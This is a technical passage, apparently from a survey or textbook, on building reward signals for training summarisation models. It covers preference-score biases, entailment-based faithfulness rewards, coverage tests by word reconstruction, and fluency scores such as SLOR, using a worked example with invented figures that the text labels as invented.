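Candidate A, "The council did approve the plan", is harder to judge because a reader who hasn't seen the newspaper sentence can't tell that it is false. Suppose half the judges skip the source, and 60% of them choose A over B because A is longer and more emphatic. The other half check the source, and all choose B. A then wins 30% of the comparisons, which puts its score 0.85 below B's under the Bradley–Terry model. Judges can reject C, the scrambled summary, without the source, so suppose B beats it 98% of the time. C's score is then 3.89 below B's.

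| | A (false) | B (reworded) | C (scrambled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference score | −0.85 | 0 | −3.89 |
| Score minus group mean | +0.73 | +1.58 | −2.31 |

The preference model ranks the three summaries correctly, but the update still makes the false one more likely because the scrambled one lowers the mean score. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. Every judge notices bad language and only some notice false statements, so a preference score tends to penalize bad language more heavily. A model that reads the source can still learn to catch some errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the larger reward model preferred the original summary 97.2% of the time over a version that swapped the people's roles.

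Surface features also affect preferences, although each effect seems weak by itself. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that people have a consistent but modest preference for longer answers and a slight one for a joyful or affectionate tone. *PIKA* (2025) examined a reward model's choices among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the model picked the longest answer for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. This bias is mild for judging finished answers, but a policy in training can keep adding words as long as they increase the reward.

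The obvious remedy is to penalize length. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with GRPO, a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and a preference model of 8 billion, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter but also more confident in tone. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, but held steady on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to correlations among features such as length, confidence and flattery. When the policy can no longer gain reward through one of these features, they argue, training pushes it toward another. Short answers also leave less room for hedging, which may be part of the reason.

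The problem appears only in what the policy writes after training on the corrected reward, so a test on a fixed set of answers would not reveal it. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule the problem out.

### Judging summaries by three criteria

If an overall preference mixes several properties, a developer can ask about each property separately. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called FeedSum to test whether this helps. They took 14,000 documents from seven sources, had 13 language models summarise them, and had a small and a large Llama model judge the summaries. The large Llama model was also one of the 13 summarisers, so it judged some of its own summaries. After filtering, about 125,000 summaries remained.

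A small and a large model judged the summaries under four schemes. In two of them, one for each model, the model gave each summary a single score from 1 to 5. In another, the large model scored faithfulness, completeness (also called coverage) and conciseness separately on the same scale. In the most detailed scheme, the large model checked the summary piece by piece and reported the percentage of sentences that were factually correct, the percentage of the document's key facts that the summary included, and the percentage of sentences that contained a key fact.

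Song and colleagues averaged the scores in schemes that used three criteria, and formed 92,000 pairs of a better and a worse summary under each scheme. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. Human annotators checked the trained models' summaries of 70 documents. The correlation column shows how well each scheme's scores matched human scores on a separate dataset.

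| Judgements used in training | Correlation with human scores | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 | 0.774 |
| Small judge, one score | 0.358 | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 | 0.787 |
| Large judge, one score | 0.470 | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 | 0.820 |
| Large judge, three scores | 0.589 | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Large judge, three percentages | 0.649 | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 | 0.879 |

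Asking the judge for three scores instead of one brought its scores closer to human judgement but did not improve the trained model. The model improved when the judge had to check individual sentences and facts. With coarse scores, the judge mostly separated summaries by which system wrote them. In the three-score scheme, 81.2% of the rejected summaries came from the three pre-LLM summarisers, compared with 30.9% in the most detailed scheme. A policy trained on the coarse pairs mainly learns to write like a modern language model, which it already does.

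The best scheme isn't fully reference-free, though, because completeness and conciseness depend on key facts that Song and colleagues extracted from human-written reference summaries. Faithfulness depends only on the source, so its rise from 0.947 to 0.980 is the result that best supports reference-free judging.

Separate criteria also let Song and colleagues measure how training for one affects the others. On the automatic judge's scores, training for conciseness alone raised conciseness from 0.450 to 0.892 but cut completeness from 0.583 to 0.493. Training for completeness alone raised completeness to 0.640 and lowered faithfulness slightly, from 0.864 to 0.846. Training on the average of the three criteria improved all of them.

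The same pairs worked badly in reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on them and used it with PPO, and the policy averaged 0.619, below the untrained model's 0.632 and well below DPO's 0.735. They attribute this to the reward model, which had to compress three criteria into one number and whose scores correlated at 0.781 with the large judge's. The PPO set-up differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish that PPO itself is at fault, but it does show that careful separate judgements can lose their value when a developer merges them before training the reward model.

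### Criterion scores for grammar correction

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURE, an evaluator that scores corrections of ungrammatical sentences. SURE uses only the faulty sentence and the proposed correction. It keeps the criteria separate within the model, which outputs an overall score and one score each for grammaticality, faithfulness and fluency.

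Three language models compared pairs of corrections, and Ryu and colleagues kept only pairs on which all three agreed about the overall winner. From these they drew 2,400 pairs for training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{span}},$$

where the first term compares overall scores, the second compares the criterion scores, and the third trains the model to recognise whether a correction fixed each marked error. References helped to locate those errors in the training data, but SURE does not use them afterwards.

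On a benchmark of human judgements that includes fluent rewrites, SURE picked the better of two corrections 80.8% of the time. A prompted GPT-4 did about as well, at 79.7%, while ERRANT, a standard metric that counts edits shared with a reference, scored 51.7%. ERRANT ranked a set of fluent human rewrites last of 14 systems, whereas the human judges and SURE both ranked them first. Ryu and colleagues tested SURE only as an evaluator, so its performance as a training reward is unknown.

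In the training labels, the overall winner also won on grammaticality in 2,367 of the 2,400 pairs and on fluency in 2,179, but on faithfulness in only 1,264, or 53%. Preference may nearly ignore faithfulness, but the low figure could also come from the judging, for two reasons. The judges had to name a winner on every criterion, even when both corrections kept the meaning equally well. They also judged faithfulness poorly. On pairs with human labels, their unanimous verdicts were right 84.2% of the time on fluency but only 56.1% on faithfulness. They did better in a smaller check, matching a human consensus on faithfulness in 21 of 25 cases.

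The weakness carries over to SURE. Across correction systems, its faithfulness and fluency scores are almost uncorrelated, which Ryu and colleagues take as a sign that the two measure different things, but noise in the faithfulness score could also explain this. On another dataset, SURE's faithfulness score identified the better correction in 53.8% of pairs, compared with 66.9% for its fluency score. The faithfulness score reached 73.4% on pairs where the human scores were far apart, so it can often detect large differences, but it is too coarse to separate similar outputs in a GRPO group.

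### One score or several

The argument for a single preference score is that people already weigh the properties of a text when they choose, and can take account of qualities that no list includes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *JudgmentBench*. They generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality and had practising lawyers either compare two answers or score each against a list of criteria. Comparisons recovered the intended order better (0.669 against 0.542 on a pairwise measure) and took less than half the time. However, the intended order was set by the prompts used to generate the answers, and those prompts may have created differences in polish that are easy to spot in a comparison. The criteria were also detailed lists of points to add or subtract, so the result is stronger evidence against such lists than against asking which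 answer is more faithful.

Separate scores make faults visible and let the developer decide how much each should matter. A single score also weights different aspects of quality, but the judges' habits and instructions set those weights, and the developer can't change them without collecting new judgements. Separate scores don't remove every bias, though. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) still had to correct for length in reward models that each learned a single aspect of quality.

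A developer composing a reward can keep the overall preference score and add a separate measure of whatever judges tend to miss. In the council example, suppose a checker that tests whether the source contradicts a summary gives A a 0 and the other two summaries a 1. Adding that score to the preference score with a weight of $w$ changes A's advantage from 0.73 to $0.73 - \tfrac{2}{3}w$. Any weight above about 1.1 makes the advantage negative, so training makes the false summary less likely.

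## Faithfulness and coverage as sub-rewards

In the council example, adding a working faithfulness checker to the preference score was enough to make training discourage the false summary. To build such a checker, the developer has to decide what counts as support and find a program that can detect it. A policy can also earn a faithfulness reward by saying almost nothing, so the reward usually needs to be combined with one that measures coverage.

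### Support, importance and truth

An output is faithful if the source supports everything in it. It has good coverage if it keeps the source's important content. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of about 96,000 summaries with human ratings, raters answer yes or no to whether all the information in a summary is "fully attributable to the source article" and whether the summary captures the article's main ideas.

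Neither faithfulness nor coverage is the same as truth. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) separates faithfulness to a given source from factuality, which concerns knowledge of the world. Under the *SEAHORSE* rules, a summary that repeats an article's mistake still counts as attributable. A correct statement can also be unfaithful. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe a summary that called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article mentioned him without giving his job. They accept that the description was correct, but the summary was unfaithful because the article didn't include it.

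Suppose the newspaper got the harbour vote wrong and the council had approved the plan. "The council did approve the plan" (candidate A) would then be true but unfaithful, and "Councillors rejected the proposal" (candidate B) would be false but faithful. A scorer given only the source and the output can't detect the newspaper's mistake.

### How to get full marks without summarising

A policy can get a perfect faithfulness score by copying one sentence from the source, however unimportant, and a perfect coverage score by copying the whole source. Copying the whole source also gets a perfect faithfulness score, so adding the two scores together doesn't remove the problem. The developer has to limit or penalize the length of the output.

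Even partial copying has a visible effect on ratings. One of the nine systems in *SEAHORSE* was PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, given a single example of the task. In 14% of its summaries, the first fifth matched the opening of the article exactly. Raters found 71% of its summaries attributable, the highest share of any system, but judged that only 57% captured the main ideas. A version of PaLM fine-tuned for summarisation rarely copied this way. Raters found 69% of its summaries attributable and judged that 71% captured the main ideas. Some of the difference in coverage may come from summaries that raters couldn't understand at all, which were more common with the version that wasn't fine-tuned.

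### The entailment reward

The standard automatic test of faithfulness uses a classifier from natural language inference (NLI). The classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails (implies) the hypothesis. For a reward, the source is the premise and the policy's output is the hypothesis. The reward can be the probability itself or its logarithm, which Roit and colleagues use.

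The table shows both applied to the council candidates, with invented but plausible probabilities. Candidate C is the scrambled sentence "Plan the approve not did council the."

| | A (false) | B (reworded) | C (scrambled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of entailment | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Probability minus group mean | −0.40 | +0.53 | −0.12 |
| Log-probability | −3.91 | −0.05 | −1.20 |
| Log-probability minus group mean | −2.19 | +1.67 | +0.52 |

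Both versions favour B, even though it shares almost no words with the source. The logarithm stretches differences between low probabilities, so A lowers the mean enough that the update makes the scrambled text more likely. Roit and colleagues point out that NLI models are meant for grammatical input, so the classifier's estimate for C is unreliable.

Entailment is a stricter test than the absence of contradiction. "Councillors rejected the proposal after a stormy debate" contradicts nothing in the newspaper sentence, which never mentions a debate. A checker that looks only for contradictions would accept the added debate, but an entailment reward should penalize it.

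### One score per text or per claim

A single probability for a 300-word answer gives no indication of which part is wrong. *HalluScan* (2026) therefore uses a language model to split the output into separate claims $c_1, \dots, c_N$, finds the most relevant passage $e_j$ of the source for each, and averages the probabilities:

$$F(x, y) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} P(\text{entailment} \mid e_j, c_j)$$

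*HalluScan* reports one minus this average as a hallucination score. When the average is used as a reward, well-supported claims can make up for a fabricated one. Nine supported claims at 0.98 and one fabricated claim at 0.02 average 0.88, and adding ten more supported claims at 0.98 raises the average to 0.93, even though the fabricated claim remains. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trains a model for medical reasoning, prevents this by setting a minimum that every claim must reach. Above the minimum, the average still rewards stronger support.

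Scoring sentence by sentence also encourages padding. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), small reasoning models received +1 for each reasoning sentence that was faithful to the context and −1 for each that wasn't. The models began to write steps that were correct but added no information, a smaller-scale version of the one-copied-sentence trick, and the researchers had to penalize them.

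### Training summarisers on entailment

Roit and colleagues tested the entailment reward on XSum, a set of BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary for the rest. Journalists often put details in the opening that they don't repeat later, so a model trained on these references learns to add unsupported information. In the study's ratings, only 23.6% of the references were attributable to their articles.

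The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on the references in the usual way. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using an NLI model of the same size to score each finished summary. The reward was

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the supervised model and $\pi$ the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. One version used a weak penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) and the other a stronger one ($\alpha = 0.2$), with a lower sampling temperature that made its choice of words less random. This stage needed no references.

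For comparison, they trained another supervised model on only the references the classifier judged to be entailed. Three people then answered yes-or-no questions about each system's summaries of 100 articles.

| System | Entailed, by classifier | Attributable, by raters | Salient | Concise | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, filtered references | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
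| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weak penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

With the weak penalty, the share of attributable summaries rose by 29 points according to the raters and 31 according to the classifier. The improvement was therefore real, but the classifier greatly overestimated the absolute level. It accepted nearly 95% of the final summaries, while the raters rejected 43%. The policy had little left to gain from the reward by then, so more training on it would not have removed the remaining errors. Of the 39 rejected summaries that Roit and colleagues examined, 28 had small additions such as names, numbers or job titles, and the classifier had accepted most of these. They suspect that it relied on world knowledge, as it may have done with the ambassador.

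The researchers had expected the summaries to become less informative, since a policy can avoid errors by copying or by leaving things out. The share of summary words that also occur in the article rose from 69% to 75%, but the copied stretches remained very short. Omission was more common than copying. The researchers picked 60 summaries for which the classifier's label had changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the suspected offence in a report of an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a detail with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth".

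Raters nevertheless found the shorter summaries more salient, meaning better at conveying the important information. XSum summaries are single sentences, and many of the lost details were probably made up. The rise in conciseness may partly reflect the same improvement in attribution. In *SEAHORSE*, raters who found a summary unattributable almost always marked it as not concise too, because their instructions linked the two.

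The balance depended on the size of the policy. Summary length changed only slightly for policies with 770 million or 11 billion parameters trained with the stronger penalty, but the policy with 220 million parameters exploited the reward by writing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger supervised model is a better anchor because it assigns a lower probability to summaries that have lost their content.

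They also compared their method with the policy from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, on the same Reddit posts. The classifier labeled 94.1% of the supervised model's summaries as entailed, 94.6% of the preference-trained policy's, and 99.4% of the entailment-trained model's. A separate metric based on question answering, which was not used in training, gave scores of 74.3, 74.2 and 77.6, respectively. Preference training thus added almost nothing to faithfulness by either measure. However, the preference-trained policy's summaries were 40% longer than the entailment-trained model's and may have covered more. No human raters compared the two.

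### Coverage as a fill-in-the-blank test

An entailment reward gives no credit for including something important. Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, measure coverage by testing whether a summary helps a model to restore words missing from the source. The test has four steps:

1. A program finds the 15 words that are most characteristic of the document, meaning frequent in it but rare in other documents, and blanks out every occurrence.
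2. A language model reads the summary and the blanked document and fills in the gaps. The share it gets right is the raw coverage.
3. The model fills in the gaps again with an empty summary, to measure how much it can guess from the surrounding text.
4. The program subtracts the second result from the first.

Without a summary, the model restored 0.334 of the blanks on average. With the human-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles, it restored 0.726, so the coverage of those summaries is the difference, 0.392. Copying the first 46 words of each article, about the same length as the summaries, gave a coverage of only 0.315, so the test can give credit for information expressed in new words. Training the model that fills the blanks doesn't require human summaries either. Laban and colleagues used the first 50 words of each document instead.

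Some documents are easier to guess than others, and the subtraction makes scores comparable across them. It has no effect on training when the update compares summaries of the same document, as it did here and does in GRPO.

Coverage doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose the program blanks out four words of the newspaper sentence: "The city ___ ___ 7 to 4 on Tuesday against the ___ ___." A model could probably guess "council" and "voted" without a summary. The false summary, A, also supplies "plan", which raises the share of words restored from two in four to three in four, so A's coverage is 0.25. B has "proposal" instead. If the model fills the gap with that word, the answer counts as wrong and B scores 0. The scrambled summary also contains "plan", so it could score 0.25 too.

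Laban and colleagues added a fluency score to coverage and trained separate summarisers for different lengths. Fixing the length is important because longer summaries restore more words (the correlation between length and raw coverage was 0.56). The 45-word summariser reached a coverage of 0.404, slightly above the human-written summaries. But when the lead author checked 200 of its summaries without knowing which system had written them, 24% contradicted the article, an error the reward did not penalise. The rates for two supervised systems were 11% and 31%, so 24% was not unusually bad for the time.

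### Reconstructing an agent's history

The same idea now serves to compress the histories of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools and reading the results. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, train a 2-billion-parameter model to replace the older part of such a history with a summary. During training, a program hides about half of that older part in blocks of roughly 512 tokens. A frozen language model tries to rewrite the hidden blocks with the help of the summary, and another model judges the result. It estimates recall $r_i$, the share of block $i$ that the reconstruction recovered, and precision $p_i$, the share of the reconstruction that the original block supports. The reward for a summary $S$ is

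$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{i \in \Omega} (r_i + p_i) - \lambda \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. The Summary Loop requires exact words, whereas this judge can accept a paraphrase. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a summary of the maximum length loses only 0.1 from a possible 2, but a stronger penalty of 0.2 made the results worse.

The table gives scores on web research (DeepSearchQA), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about long chat histories (LongMemEval-S).

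| What the agent reads | DeepSearchQA | SWE-bench Verified | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summary, untrained model | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Summary, trained on a judge's overall rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Summary, trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

On the two agent tasks, the reconstruction-trained summaries kept most of the performance of the full history at about a quarter of the cost. They lost much more on the chat histories, where a question may concern any small detail. Rewarding a summary for what another model could recover from it worked better on all three tests than rewarding it for a judge's overall rating. This comparison is the most useful one for reward design because the two versions had the same training data and length penalty.

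Reconstruction still leaves a gap. If a summariser adds an invented sentence to a set of true ones, the true ones remain just as useful for restoring the source. In SumOne, the invention lowers the reward if it misleads the reconstruction, but otherwise costs only its length. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, point out this problem and reverse the direction of the test. Instead of asking how well the summary predicts the source, they ask how much the source helps to predict each token of the summary:

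$$\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{q(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{q(y_i \mid y_{<i})}$$

Here $q$ is a model's probability for the next token, conditioned on the source $x$ only in the numerator. The term is positive when the source makes a token more likely. The newspaper sentence doesn't make the words "stormy debate" more likely, so they should add nothing to the summary's score or lower it.

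Jeong and colleagues paired this score with a coverage reward, which measures how well the summary predicts information the agent will need later, such as the answers to prepared questions. The coverage reward is not strictly reference-free, since it uses answers hidden from the summariser. Adding the faithfulness score to the coverage and task rewards cut the share of contradicted claims in notes about chatbot users from 6.5% to 4.3% and nearly doubled the number of supported claims. In summaries of scientific papers, the share of contradicted claims rose slightly, from 0.6% to 1.1%, but the score on questions about the papers rose from 51.5% to 66.4%. The addition therefore improved faithfulness when the summariser had to infer a user's goals and preferences, but not when it could take its claims from explicit text.

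### How accurate the checkers are

Every faithfulness reward depends on a program that can tell supported from unsupported text. The obvious choice today is to prompt a large language model. Gehrmann tested this on 7,793 summaries from *SEAHORSE*, giving several models the same instructions as the human raters. The table compares how well these models and earlier methods correlate with the human ratings.

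| Attribution checker | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L between summary and article | 0.13 |
| Multilingual NLI model | 0.43 |
| Prompted language models | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Model trained on *SEAHORSE* ratings | 0.59 |

The dedicated model, with 13 billion parameters, beat every prompted model, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. There are two reasons to be cautious about this gap. First, the figures for the three earlier methods are identical to those in *SEAHORSE*, which come from the full test set, whereas Gehrmann left out the part based on how-to guides. Second, the dedicated model was trained on the same pool of ratings and may have picked up the raters' habits. The prompted models agreed with the raters on 70 to 74% of summaries, about as often as two raters agree with each other (73%). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89%. Both date from 2025, and newer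 models may do better.

Other findings on prompted judges conflict. Gehrmann cites Huang and colleagues, who found that prompted judges outperformed dedicated evaluators, but also cites *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024), which found low correlations for prompted judges of summaries. The disagreement may come partly from how closely each test resembles the dedicated model's training data. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that fine-tuned judges did better than GPT-4 on the kind of data they were trained on, but could not replace it in general. The *SEAHORSE* model, however, does carry over to other summarisation datasets, and beat a strong English NLI model on all five in one benchmark. A developer who has ratings for the task therefore has good reason to train a checker, and one who doesn't can start with a prompted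 model.

Coverage seems at least as hard to judge. Raters agreed on main ideas 68% of the time, and the model trained on their answers had a correlation of 0.50.

The checker's accuracy also affects how to combine scores for separate claims. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared language-model judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the weakest on up to 29%. If a checker wrongly rejects one faithful sentence in ten, at random, a fully faithful ten-sentence summary has only a 35% chance of passing a rule that every sentence must be supported. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of such mistakes, but it also reduces the penalty for claims that really are invented.

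### Learning from two imperfect metrics

When no single checker is reliable, a developer can use several and trust them only where they agree. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) do this in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, using two metrics that need fairly little compute. SBERTScore measures how similar a summary's sentences are to those of the source, and SummaC-Conv applies an NLI model to the two texts piece by piece.

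For each document, the model being trained writes two nearly identical summaries, such as its two most probable ones. Each metric scores both, and the program records only which summary scored higher, so the metrics can use different scales. If the metrics score different summaries higher, the program discards the pair. The remaining pairs become training data for DPO, which Song and colleagues used. Because the summaries in a pair differ little in style, a factual difference is more likely to explain why one scored higher.

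A label is more likely to be right when both metrics agree on it. If each metric picks the better summary 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of the agreed labels are right. In the experiments, the metrics agreed on 63 to 73% of pairs. But real metrics make some of the same errors, so the true gain in accuracy is probably smaller.

The table shows results on AlignScore, a factuality metric that took no part in the training.

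| Model | XSum before | XSum after | Reddit before | Reddit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 89.6 | 93.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 91.4 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 |

The older models gained most, and BART matched models many times its size. Using two metrics was safer than using one, since a single metric sometimes made LLaMA or DeepSeek less factual. Discarding the disputed pairs improved the result in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five, all with BART or GPT-J. By contrast, training on general human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models that Ye and colleagues tried it on.

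They had also tried using metric scores directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, but the policy often lost its ability to summarise unless both it and the metric were large. Converting the scores to preferences avoided this, but there was still a trade-off between factuality and detail. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, the new summaries won only 39 to 51% of comparisons with those from before the factuality training. ChatGPT said the summaries it preferred had more detail, some of it excessive, while the new ones left details out. The method doesn't reward coverage, so the training didn't encourage the policy to keep those details.

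## Fluency sub-rewards and pass-or-fail checks

The coverage test in *The Summary Loop* never blanks out articles, pronouns or punctuation. Laban and colleagues point out that training on coverage alone therefore doesn't reward a policy for writing proper English. They add a fluency score to reward this, and a few pass-or-fail checks to penalize flaws that appeared in the policy's output during training.

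### Form apart from content

*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) defines a fluent text as natural, grammatical and easy to read, as though a native speaker had written it, whether or not it is factually accurate. In the council example, the false summary, A, therefore passes on fluency, and only the scrambled one, C, fails.

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues give an extreme case in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025). A translation system that ignored its input and printed a random text in the target language would produce perfectly natural output that was useless as a translation.

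A developer can prompt a language model to judge fluency. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives one such prompt, which uses a scale from 1 to 5 and lists formatting problems, wrong capitals and sentence fragments as faults. The prompt also includes the source document, though the model can judge fluency without it.

### Average log-probability

A cheaper method uses the probabilities that a language model gives to each token. A frozen model reads the output $y$, and the program averages the logarithms:

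$$\text{LM}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \ln p(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Without the division by length, every extra token would lower the score. Some developers use perplexity, $e^{-\text{LM}(y)}$, for which lower is better. *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (Hyun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) converts perplexity to a reward between 0 and 1 with $e^{-\text{perplexity}/\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ sets how steeply the reward falls as perplexity rises.

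The main flaw is that a probable text isn't necessarily a fluent one. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, compare "He is a citizen of France" with "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Both are equally fluent, but the second gets a lower score because Tuvalu is a rarer word. Their correction, the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), subtracts what the words would score on frequency alone:

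$$\text{SLOR}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\ln p(y) - \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \ln p_u(y_i)\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the model's probability for the whole text and $p_u$ is a word's frequency regardless of context. The table shows both scores for the council candidates, using invented but plausible figures.

| | A (false) | B (reworded) | C (scrambled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −4.0 | −5.0 | −9.0 |
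| Average log-frequency of the words | −6.9 | −8.8 | −6.7 |
| SLOR | 2.9 | 3.8 | −2.3 |

Plain log-probability and SLOR both rank the scrambled text last. Plain log-probability ranks A above B, "Councillors rejected the proposal", because B uses rarer words. SLOR corrects for word rarity and ranks B above A, but this ranking does not depend on B being true.

Kann and colleagues tested these scores on 2,955 shortened sentences and paragraphs produced by four systems. People had rated the fluency of these texts from 1 to 3.

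| Score | References needed | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.325 |
| Average log-probability | 0 | 0.403 |
| SLOR | 0 | 0.454 |
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 0.406 |
| ROUGE-L, best match | 3 to 5 | 0.429 |

SLOR uses no references but correlated best with the human ratings, though its lead over ROUGE-L with several references is small. None of the correlations is high, partly because the raters often disagreed. For training, the correlations within a single system matter more, since a GRPO group contains outputs of one policy. SLOR's within-system correlations were only 0.26 to 0.36. Those of ROUGE-L with several references ranged from 0.01 to 0.47 and were higher than SLOR's on two of the four systems.

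That test used a small language model from 2018, so a current model may do better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes the SLOR formula itself as the most robust of the scoring functions that researchers had compared for predicting which sentences people find acceptable.

### Probable messages and repeated phrases

SLOR corrects for rare words but not for surprising statements. "The man bit the dog" has the same words as "The dog bit the man", but a language model will probably give it a lower likelihood. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain that a sentence's probability combines how likely people are to express its message with how correctly the sentence expresses it. The first can outweigh the second. For instance, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons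 emerge", since people seldom write about several moons.

A fluency reward based on probability may therefore favour the expected claim over the true one. If newspapers report more approvals than rejections, sentence A gains a little probability from its content. Hu and colleagues show that this problem shrinks when the two sentences have nearly the same meaning. On 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, probability helped identify the grammatical sentence within a matched pair, but it separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they were unmatched. Outputs in a GRPO group share a source, so the faithful ones come close to being matched in meaning.

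A policy can also raise its average log-probability by repeating itself, because a language model tends to give a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared in the text. SLOR doesn't fix this, because it corrects for how common a word is in the language, not in the text. It may even make the problem worse, since a rare word gets a very high SLOR when the context makes it predictable.

### Comparing the output with its source

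Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, trained a model to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler language. A version trained without any fluency reward began a paragraph about a Mars rover with "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". They needed a fluency reward because short fragments with extra full stops raised the simplicity score.

Their fluency score compares the output $y$ with its own source $x$:

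$$F(x, y) = 1 - \frac{\text{LM}(x) - \text{LM}(y)}{1.3}, \quad \text{clipped to between 0 and 1}$$

Suppose the source has an average log-probability of −3.00 and the output −3.65. The gap is 0.65, so the score is 0.5. In natural logarithms, this gap means the output's tokens are typically about half as probable as the source's. The score is 0 if the gap is 1.3 or more, and 1 if the output is at least as probable as its source.

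The comparison handles rare names differently from SLOR. A source paragraph about Tuvalu already has a low log-probability, so a rewrite that keeps the name loses little. Because the score is capped at 1, the policy gains nothing by making its text more predictable than the source. Laban and colleagues set the scale to 1.3 so that human-written simplifications average 0.9. They used those texts only for this choice, and computing the score requires no reference.

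### A discriminator that keeps learning

When a fixed language model scores fluency, its flaws stay the same throughout training, and the policy can learn to exploit them over thousands of updates. In *Keep it Simple*, Laban and colleagues mention altered capitalisation as one trick a generator can learn.

Their earlier system, *The Summary Loop*, trained on a log-probability fluency score. Its summaries averaged 0.627 on that score, slightly more than human-written summaries (0.612), but when the lead author checked 200 summaries, 18% contained an ungrammatical sentence. An older supervised system averaged only 0.508, but 7% of its summaries had ungrammatical sentences. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that such a score encourages likely word sequences, which aren't always grammatical.

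*Keep it Simple* therefore adds a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a paragraph is not machine-generated. It trains on the original paragraphs, labelled 1, and the policy's outputs, labelled 0. Whenever 2,000 examples have accumulated, the program retrains the classifier on 90% of them and keeps the version that does best on the rest. If the policy learns a trick, the trick soon appears in many examples labelled 0, and the classifier can learn to penalize it.

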